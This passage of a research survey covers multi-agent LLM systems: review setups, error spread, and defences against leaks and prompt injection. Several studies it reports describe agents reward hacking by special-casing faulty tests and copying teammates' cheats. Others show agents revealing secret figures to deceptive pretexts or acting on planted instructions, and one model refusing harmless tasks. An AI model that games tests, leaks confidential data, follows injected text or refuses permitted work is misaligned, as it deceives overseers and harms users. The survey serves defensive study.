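Claude and GPT-5.4 together found more errors than two fresh-session reviews by Claude. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Their combined total was 85 (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for the two Claude reviews (p = 0.006 after correction).

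GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 artifacts where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The headline result also came from a favourable run. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. These figures measure only recall, so they exclude the false alarms that had counted against second rounds in Song's earlier experiment.

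The October paper also contains Song's closest test of restricting what a reviewer sees. Each model reviewed the same artifacts with and without the user's original request, which contained the requirements.

| Reviewer | F1 with the request | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 23.8% | 28.6% |

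Withholding the requirements had no clear effect. Song didn't test the differences for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash falls to 0.9 points if failed reviews count as zero. The difference for Claude is larger but not significant after correction (p = 0.23).

Many of the planted errors were wrong facts or contradictions, which a reviewer can spot without seeing the requirements. So the result may not hold for faults that depend on a requirement, such as the rule about empty titles.

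### What remains of Song's claim

Song based the conclusion that restriction is necessary for effective verification on the first experiment's 4-point gain, the failure of repeated rounds, and the pilot in which the verifier approved everything. The gain has mostly disappeared, the repeated rounds did better with more information, and the pilot covered three artifacts and had no comparison group.

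One example supports Song's scheme of separate analysts. One analyst concluded that a benchmark problem had a faulty test. Another, who hadn't seen that conclusion, found signs that the model had also memorised an answer to the problem. Song argues that a single analyst would probably have stopped at the first explanation. But no experiment in the series compared analysts who read each other's conclusions with analysts who didn't.

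The data support starting a new session for a second review. A capable reviewer model from another company may also find errors that the first model misses. These findings don't show that agents in AutoGen, CrewAI or MetaGPT generally share too much.

### When the author's record helps

In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, GitHub and Monash University found some benefit from showing reviewers a record of the coding agent's work. Three coding models each attempted 113 tasks, and the researchers recorded each agent's messages, tool calls and test results. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the resulting 339 programs, with or without those records. The researchers scored the reviews against a list of 882 problems that a model had drawn up by comparing the programs with reference solutions.

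Reviewers that saw only the code changes and the surrounding project found 23.0% of these problems. With the full record they found 25.9%, though the record helped in only four of the six combinations of coding model and review tool. Selecting and organising the material worked better. Reviewers found 29.0% when given only the messages, and 30.4% when they first turned the record into a list of questions to check, each linked to evidence.

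In one case, a coding agent wrote that its new function would respect developers' custom settings. The reviewer tested this claim and found it was false. The programmer's note that deletion works could be useful in the same way if the tester treats it as a claim to check.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the record contained the user's request, and reviewers without the record received no separate task description. Some of the gain may come from knowing what the program was supposed to do. The study also measured recall, not whether every finding was correct.

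The full record didn't help when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed code that it had written itself. With the record, it found two fewer of the 185 problems using one review tool and one fewer using the other. This could be because a model is too ready to accept its own reasoning, but the differences are tiny, and the list of questions improved these reviews too.

### Enforcing a restriction with access rights

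Telling a reviewer to ignore certain material is a weaker safeguard than removing access to it. For example, Song's GPT-5.4 reviews ran in a coding tool that can open files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of the findings mention the answer files, but Song can't rule out that the model had access to them.

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a writing system that enforces its restrictions in software:

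1. A *Composer* drafts a text from source documents.
2. A *Corroborator* compares the draft with the sources. It sends the draft back if any claim lacks support.
3. A *Critic* judges the argument and gives a score out of 100, without access to the sources. A draft that scores below the threshold, typically 85, goes back to the Composer.

The Critic has no tool for opening source documents, so no instruction can make it read them. Waites withholds them because a reviewer who knows the evidence may not notice when a draft fails to explain it. The Corroborator, however, needs the sources to detect invented claims.

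Song's scheme hides each analyst's conclusions from the other analysts, while Waites uses access rights to hide source material from one checker, the Critic. But the Critic is not fully shielded from the verdict of the other checker, the Corroborator. Its tools can list feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports, and it receives only drafts that the Corroborator has approved.

Waites ran the system on 474 writing tasks, and it completed 69% of them. The Corroborator reviewed 733 drafts and classed 381 (52%) as fabricated. One unsupported claim was enough for that label, so the figure doesn't mean that half the drafts were false. The Corroborator also rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own features, partly because the documentation didn't mention features that did exist.

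In the 98 projects with complete scores, the average score rose by 24.9 points between the first and last drafts. But the Critic supplied both the feedback and the scores, and revision continued until the Critic approved the draft, so some increase was almost inevitable. The study had no control group, such as a single agent or a Critic with access to the sources. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. The results show that developers can build such restrictions at a low cost of about $0.29 per completed task, but they don't show that the restrictions improve the writing.

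Software can also accidentally limit what a reviewer sees. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, found that their program had accepted reviews as successful even when the reviewer had received only part of the input, and they fixed the fault. In a pilot of 20 development steps, a reviewer from a different provider raised a substantial point in eight, but with so few steps the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

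### Making reviewers show their evidence

Song's verifier approved everything it read. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) reports a similar problem and addresses it without hiding any information. In its system, a main agent writes code, a reviewer looks for faults, and a critic checks the review. The main agent edits the code only after the reviewer and critic have finished exchanging messages.

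Qiu and Gill used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three tests: 105 programming problems, reviews of 100 proposed code changes, and 500 software repairs. The review score measures agreement with human reviewers' comments.

| Method | Problems solved | Review F1 | Repairs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| One reviewer | 77% | 49.5% | – |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 50.3% | – |
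| Three separate reviewers and one to combine their reports | 82% | 50.1% | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 45.7% | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and critic with an evidence rule | – | 53.3% | – |

The reviewer and critic did best on the programming problems and repairs, but at first they did worst on the reviews. In one review, the critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. It looks to a developer as if two agents have checked the code and found it sound.

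Qiu and Gill changed only the instructions. The critic now had to agree, cite code that contradicted the reviewer, or state a concern it couldn't yet prove. If it stated a concern, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed or refuted the suspected bug. The F1 score rose from 45.7% to 53.3%. This may overstate the benefit, because they designed these instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark.

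The other results don't isolate the effect of discussion either. On the programming problems, the main agent could revise its code several times with both a reviewer and a critic, but only once after a single review. On the repair tasks, the method used about 4.5 times as many tokens as working without a reviewer, and it sometimes did harm there too. In one task, the reviewer asked about a use that nobody had requested, the critic didn't challenge the question, and the main agent made extra changes that broke the program.

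### When the reviewer can rewrite the work

A reviewer can also make a draft worse without having read any of the writer's reasoning. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw only the problem and the finished draft, couldn't run the code, and had to submit a final program.

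| Writer | No reviewer | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

When GPT-5.5, the weaker of the two at these problems, reviewed Claude's drafts, the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8% (p = 0.046 after correction). In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with a new one that failed. Claude's reviews much improved GPT-5.5's results, but the pair still solved slightly fewer problems than Claude alone and cost almost twice as much.

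Some of the fixes had little to do with finding bugs. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the grading program from reading a solution.

Zuodong Xiang, one of the researchers, said in LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) that developers "always want a more capable model" as the reviewer. The data don't support "always", since GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts by 12.9 points. Claude may have left fewer mistakes for any reviewer to find, making a rewrite more likely to worsen the draft than improve it.

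Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether a change is necessary, and to keep the writer's structure when in doubt. In the to-do team, the tester could report the deletion bug, include two tasks that reproduce it, and leave the fix to the programmer. A mistaken report would take some of the programmer's time but wouldn't automatically replace working code.

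## How errors and cheating spread between agents

Agents other than reviewers also repeat each other's mistakes. In most teams, each agent builds on earlier work, so one agent's false statement can pass through many others. Experiments from 2026 show that a way of cheating on tests can also spread through a team.

### Copied errors and common errors

Suppose the programmer in the to-do team checks the delete function and reports that it works. The tester repeats this, and the planner reads both messages and marks the feature as finished. Three agents now agree, but only one has checked anything. If the programmer's checks are right 70% of the time, this agreement justifies only 70% confidence, whereas three independent checks would justify 93%, as in the sensor example. An agent that reads the thread later may be unable to tell whether the three agents checked independently.

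Agents can also agree on something false without reading each other's messages. If three agents run on the same model, and it was trained before version 3.0 of the TaskStore library came out, each may give the current version as 2.1. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time, all three are wrong together in 0.1% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 10% of cases when they always make the same mistakes.

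A developer can tell whether agents copied an error from each other or got it from their shared model by running them again without each other's messages. A copied error should disappear, while one from the model will remain. Isolating the agents therefore helps only against copying, and errors from the model call for a different model or an outside check, such as looking up the version.

### False claims in a chain

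Errors don't necessarily grow as they move from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split every answer into individual claims and checked these against reference facts to give each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1.

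In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that the chain removed many errors but lost some correct details. The next agent corrected 35.2% of the claims and weakened 19.4%, while 21.3% stayed false and 7.3% got worse. Another 11.4% disappeared from the answer, and in 3.8% of cases the agent distorted or removed a true claim.

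Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. The scores indicate that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, so the last answer may have been better only because Llama wrote it. In a further test of all six orders, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better). But GPT-5.3 had scored about 0.418 when it wrote first, so it also did better after reading two earlier answers.

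A single agent with retrieved documents had a higher hallucination score than the three-agent chain (0.352) but also higher accuracy (0.815). Jamshidi and colleagues also describe runs with planted false claims but give no separate results for those runs.

### Dense links carry corrections too

If the tester finds the deletion bug, the correction has to reach every agent that relied on the programmer's note. In a chain, it reaches only the agents after the tester. In an all-to-all network, it reaches every agent, but they have all received the false note too.

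Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured both effects with six GPT-3.5 agents that answered general-knowledge questions. The researchers started with links between all the agents and removed them at random until only a chain was left. They took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. Then they took 500 questions that the team had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. They calculated the influence of a planted answer as:

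influence = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ/√dᵢ

Here N is the number of agents, dᵢ is the number of links agent i has, and cᵢ is 1 if changing that agent's answer changed whether the team was right, and 0 if it didn't.

Planted wrong answers had up to 19% less influence in the chain than in the all-to-all network. Planted right answers also had more influence in the all-to-all network, by 10.5%. The influence formula gives less weight to agents with many links, so the difference in the number of changed answers is probably larger. On ordinary questions, the teams did best with an intermediate number of links.

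The choice between simple patterns made little difference in a later test with GPT-4o. Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy was 82.2% with all-to-all links, 84.5% in a chain and 85.3% with random links. A program that Shen and colleagues trained to choose the links for each question reached 91.4%. It is meant to give many links to agents that are likely to be right and few to agents that are likely to be wrong, which a fixed pattern can't do.

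When the researchers gave one agent a hostile prompt, the chain and tree patterns lost the most accuracy, up to 11.8%, while the trained design lost 1.24%. One possible reason is that an agent in a chain has no second message to compare with a bad one.

### Giving later agents the original problem

Earlier research also found that chains were fragile. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems, including MetaGPT, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in systems that worked as a chain, 10.5% in those where agents talked as equals, and 5.5% in those with an agent in charge. With only two systems of each kind, other differences between them could explain part of the ranking. Among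 the tasks, performance fell most in writing code (22.6%) and least in translation (4.7%).

Two remedies recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the more vulnerable systems. One was to tell every agent to challenge the messages it received, and the other was to add an inspector that corrected messages before they were delivered.

Chains may have resisted errors in Shen and colleagues' first test because every agent also received the original question and could work out the answer again. In a software pipeline, an agent may have only the previous agent's work.

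In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on 120 arithmetic problems. Four stages, working one after another, extracted the data, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. The researchers planted a false step and a wrong value in the first stage's message. In one version, each later stage read only the previous message, while in another it also read the original problem.

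| Model | Planted error, previous message only | Planted error, with the problem | No error, previous message only | One agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 57.5% | 69.2% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 19.2% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 36.7% | 20.0% | 51.7% |

Showing the problem to only the stage right after the error raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 20.8% to about 53% and added roughly 60 tokens per problem. The benefit largely disappeared when Bu and colleagues replaced the problem's words with blanks, so it came from the content rather than the longer prompt. Passing on all earlier messages worked less well because they included the planted error.

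The false message could still reduce accuracy when the agent could see the original problem. Replacing it with an uninformative line raised accuracy by a further 20.8 points with Phi-4 and 12.5 with Llama, but made no clear difference with the two Qwen models. This is direct evidence for restricting what agents read, although the experiment only removed a message known to be false. It supports sharing the original problem more strongly. The experiment used small models and one kind of task, and a single agent beat the error-free pipeline in three of the four cases.

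A developer also needs to know which agent to help. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in six kinds of team, including chains, debates and all-to-all networks. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined these measurements along the links between agents to predict the effect on the whole team. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.47 for a formula that left out the individual agents. When the researchers used their method to find a weak agent and gave it retrieved evidence, the team's accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points and its token use rose by 16%.

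### Learning which agent to trust

An agent that can't check a statement could consider how often its source has been right. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. A model saw how two peers had answered five past questions, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. Both peers then answered a new question, and the model had to answer it too. The researchers trained small models on this task by rewarding correct answers.

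They then changed the peers' behaviour. In one test, the reliable peer gave the wrong answer and the unreliable one the right answer. In another, both were wrong. The trained Qwen 2.5-3B model got these results on mathematics questions:

| What the peers supplied | Usual roles | Roles swapped | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |

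If the model had relied on the past rounds, it would have followed the once-reliable peer into error when the roles changed. Its accuracy fell only a little, so it had mostly judged the new answers on their merits. When both peers were wrong, however, it usually followed them. The same model, trained without peers, had answered 64.9% of the questions correctly, so it probably gave up many correct answers that it could have found alone.

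Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first described how reliable each peer was, based only on the past rounds, and then received this description with the new question and answers. Training also rewarded it for naming the reliable peer. Accuracy rose to 81.1% with answers only and 100% with reasoning. However, these percentages are consistent with a test of only 37 questions, and few real peers are always right or always wrong.

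In a harder test with science questions, three of the four peers argued for wrong answers. GPT-5 mini, with no extra training, scored 82.5% alone, 75.0% when it read the peers' reasoning without their history, and 85.0% with the two-step method. Each question was worth 2.5 points, so the two-step method beat working alone by only one question and did little more than undo the harm from reading the peers.

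The Gemini models gained little when the strong peer was Gemini 3 Flash. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because models from the same family know much the same things, which would also make them prone to the same errors. Trusting a peer can also lower accuracy. When the reliable peer began giving wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%.

### One accepted cheat

*Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. For example, a programmer agent might write code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem.

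*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how this behaviour spreads, each with its design and analysis fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. About four in five used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the faulty test.

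Only 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 whose members could open a file with everyone's submissions from the previous round. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated, although the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when it was left out.

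Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The difference doesn't prove that seeing the cheat caused agents to cheat. The cheats arose during the experiment, so a problem that invites cheating would produce both more cheats to see and more agents that cheat.

Vaid therefore planted the contents of the file and changed one feature at a time, keeping the model and problems the same. With one accepted cheat in the file, 96% of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, up from 44% without the cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Because Vaid controlled what each agent saw, these increases are good evidence that seeing the cheat caused more agents to cheat. They are also a fairer measure of its effect than the jump from 7% to 94%, since the agents in the 7% group hadn't been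 told that passing code would be accepted.

An accepted cheat gives an agent a working method and a sign that the method is allowed, and both seem to affect copying. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the sign of approval had an effect. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated.

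The effect carried over to a second problem that started with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started the first problem with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The short handoff removed most of the effect, which is one reason to give subagents isolated contexts, as coding tools do.

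### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours but no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid planted only the first cheater in each network, so this gap, like the one between 94% and 4%, may partly reflect the problems themselves. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

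Sparser contact between groups may slow the spread. Cheating reached 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, and 34% in networks with random links. With so few networks, the difference could be due to chance.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the opposite ranking with earlier versions. They trained small models that learned to cheat, then showed those models' code to other models as examples. With ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The cheating also spread through shared memory and through written plans that a different agent turned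 into code.

Agents have also encountered each other's cheating outside controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents searching for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents using exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. It cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board contributed to the cheating.

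### What reduced the cheating

The most effective remedy, a warning, also spread through shared messages. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, but only 18 of 84 did when an honest agent had posted a warning in the team chat. In another, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

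To be effective, the warning had to come early and in the right place. Despite a warning, 82% of agents cheated once the file showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A note that an honest agent left in the file, above its own code, made almost no difference.

Labeling the source of a text helped little. A heading that described the file as informational reduced GPT-4.1's cheating from 86% to 80%, while a note that the test was faulty reduced it to 44%. An agent that reads another agent's work seems to benefit more from a specific correction than from a general reminder of where the work came from.

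MetaGPT's results suggest that running the code is a good defence against honest mistakes, but in Vaid's experiments the cheats were approved because the test itself was faulty. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the common file helps. CrewAI's guardrails already do something similar, since an output that fails the check doesn't go on to the next task.

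Hu and colleagues found that fewer cheats reached the final result when the programmer or a separate agent reviewed the code, but the separate agent sometimes rejected legitimate solutions.

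## Private information and planted instructions

Shared context can spread confidential facts and malicious instructions as well as mistakes. Suppose the to-do team adds a support agent that answers customers' questions. If this agent reads the programmer's messages, its context will include the database password, and a customer might talk it into revealing the password. Outsiders can also plant instructions, in an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and one agent reads the page and quotes it in a message. An agent that can send email or change files then receives the instruction as part of its assignment.

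### Questioning an agent that knows too much

Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa (2025), in *Situating AI Agents in their World*, tested the first risk with a fictional report on a pandemic that killed everyone infected. Five audiences needed different versions. For example, heads of state received the whole report, while the general public received only reassuring summaries without mortality rates.

The researchers built an AutoGen team with one GPT-4o agent for each audience. Each agent's instructions contained the policy for its audience, and the agents took turns rewriting the report in a group chat. The researchers then asked the public agent three deceptive questions, each in 30 runs, to try to get the mortality rate.

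| Pretext | AutoGen team: leaks | Comparison system: leaks |
|---|---|---|
| A demand to inform medical staff | 37% | 0% |
| A false claim that the information was no longer secret | 63% | 0% |
| A false claim that the rate was now marked for public release | 83% | 0% |

The third question exploited an exception in the public agent's policy that allowed it to share details expressly marked for the public. An agent that answered was following its policy, but it took the questioner's word that the exception applied.

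In the comparison system, a separate agent reads the full report and writes a version for each audience. The agent that deals with the public receives only the public version. As long as that version omits the mortality rate, this agent can't reveal it, which explains the zeros. The agent that writes the versions is also a language model following a policy, but members of the public can't question it directly.

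Bentley and colleagues "make no claims that Autogen is inherently insecure" and suggest that developers could build their design in AutoGen with extra code for access control. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the group chat, because the public agent had to rewrite the full report and so would have known the rate even without reading the other agents' messages.

The researchers also had the medical staff correct the disease's maximum incubation period from 7 to 10 days. The comparison system updated the right versions in every run. In the AutoGen team, some agents wrongly refused the correction, which left their versions out of date. In one case, the public agent released the new figure.

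### Why an instruction is a weaker safeguard

An instruction to keep a secret only makes a model less likely to reveal it. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success with each question, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one leak in 20 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 64%

An agent can't reveal private information it never receives. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test with 200 collaborative tasks and no attackers, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the information it had been explicitly told not to disclose, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7%.

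A secret can also affect text that doesn't seem to be about it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet trace precisely which inputs shaped a model's output. Once an agent has read a password, a cautious developer has to treat everything the agent writes, including summaries for other agents, as possibly containing that password.

Withholding a private fact from individual agents doesn't always protect it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that harmless answers can reveal the fact when combined. One agent might reveal that a customer visits a certain building every Tuesday, and another that the building contains only a cancer clinic. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests this risk with scenarios in which no agent holds the secret but someone can work it out by questioning several agents. Developers therefore have to consider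 what an outsider could learn by combining the agents' answers.

### Leaks in messages and in final answers

Checking only what a team of agents tells the user can miss most leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical task came with 29 private details, such as diagnoses or account numbers, but the agents needed only three. The table shows how often a team of two agents passed on at least one detail it didn't need.

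| Model | Final answer | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% |

The teams' final answers leaked private information less often than a single agent's, which leaked it in 43.2% of runs. But in 41.7% of the teams' runs, a message or the shared memory contained a leak even though the final answer did not. These runs were about 60% of all the team runs with a leak.

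A "leak" here includes one trusted agent telling another more than the recipient needs to know, even if no outsider sees the message. The figures therefore measure unnecessary exposure, not how often secrets reached an attacker.

In a smaller test without attacks, messages leaked in 33% of runs with CrewAI, 28% with MetaGPT, 35% with AutoGPT and 29% with LangChain. These differences are too small to rank the frameworks. El Yagoubi and colleagues used older versions of all four and didn't test AutoGen. They attribute the higher rate in their main test (68.8%) to attacks, but runs without attacks in that test leaked just as often (69.3%). They also write that every MetaGPT agent sees all the other roles' messages, but this overlooks MetaGPT's subscriptions.

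On another set of tasks without attacks, a privacy instruction reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal messages and memory only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final answer reduced leaks there to 1% and had no effect on leaks in internal messages or memory.

Newer models have the same problem. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 265 workplace tasks in which several colleagues share one system. All the agents had strong instructions to protect privacy. In one of the three arrangements tested, a single agent had everyone's data. In the other two, each person had a separate agent with only that person's data, and the agents communicated through a coordinator in one and directly in the other.

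| Average over eight models | One agent | Separate agents, coordinator | Separate agents, direct contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate facts shared | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Necessary facts gathered | 96.0% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 71.9% | 48.9% | 53.4% |

Dividing the data improved privacy, but this was partly because agents shared less of everything. They also had trouble recognizing private information when it was connected to the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, shared 0.2% of unrelated personal facts but 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason a colleague can't attend a meeting.

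When Gupta and colleagues gave separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents a partly shared memory, the agents gathered more of the facts they needed and put fewer inappropriate ones in messages. But many restricted facts leaked through the memory, and the share exposed to someone without permission rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. A crew-wide memory in CrewAI could cause the same problem if the developer doesn't limit who can search it.

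### Keeping planted instructions out of assignments

Protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect the team. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. CaMeL is a defence that divides an agent's work between two models. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program that determines which tools the agent may use. The other model reads outside material, such as web pages and emails, but can't use tools. A planted instruction may distort this model's summary but can't add a step to the program.

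This protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. The second agent treats the message as a request from its user, so its planning model reads the whole message, including any outside text the first agent copied into it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore split each message into an assignment, which the planning model reads, and data, which it can't read. Software stops the first agent from putting tool results into the assignment.

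Five models were tested on 949 tasks with planted instructions. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded. Using CaMeL in each agent reduced this to 0.2%, and splitting the messages reduced it to 0.0%. The models were also tested on 97 tasks without attacks to measure the drawbacks of these defenses.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With split messages too |
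|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, the full defence lowered its success rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

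The two models most vulnerable to attack also lost the most ability to do ordinary work. GPT-5.5 lost about 21 percentage points without any measured gain in security, because it had already resisted every attack. But the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in a large public competition.

The defence lowers task success mainly because the agent must plan before it reads. If a bug report mentions a second faulty file, an ordinary programmer agent can open that file next, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found this limitation in most of the defences it surveyed. Of the 41 works it covered, 33 also required extra computation.

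Splitting messages has been tried only in teams where each agent takes assignments from one other agent, such as an orchestrator. AutoGen's group chat and MetaGPT's message pool don't fit this pattern. The current software can also miss some cases where outside data indirectly influences an assignment.

Separating instructions from data doesn't help against planted falsehoods. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested teams of medical agents that all read the same patient record, so one planted passage could lead most of them to the same wrong answer. Existing defences looked for instructions and missed passages that resembled ordinary clinical notes. A new defence checked the record's clinical judgments against the patient's findings and had the team decide again without the unsupported judgments. On one benchmark, it cut the attacks' success rate to 4–7% and changed normal accuracy by less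 than one percentage point.

### Tracking where information may go

Ordinary access control determines whether an agent may open data, but not what the agent does with it afterwards. A programmer agent may need the database password, for example, but shouldn't post it in a public bug report. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding information-flow control, which labels data and checks the labels as the data moves.

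*SPA* (2026) describes one such system, FIDES. An agent's context takes on the labels of everything the agent has read, and the software blocks tool calls that these labels don't permit. After reading the password, the programmer might still be able to query the database but not post to a public website. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies a similar rule to planted instructions. When a model reads untrusted data, its privileges drop to those of the data's source.

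Strict labels can spread until they block harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this spread, without language models, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). An orchestrator that handles sensitive data acquires the data's label and can pass it on. Direct links between agents reduced the spread, but an all-to-all team has 10 links to monitor with five agents and 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement prevented the problem, so systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

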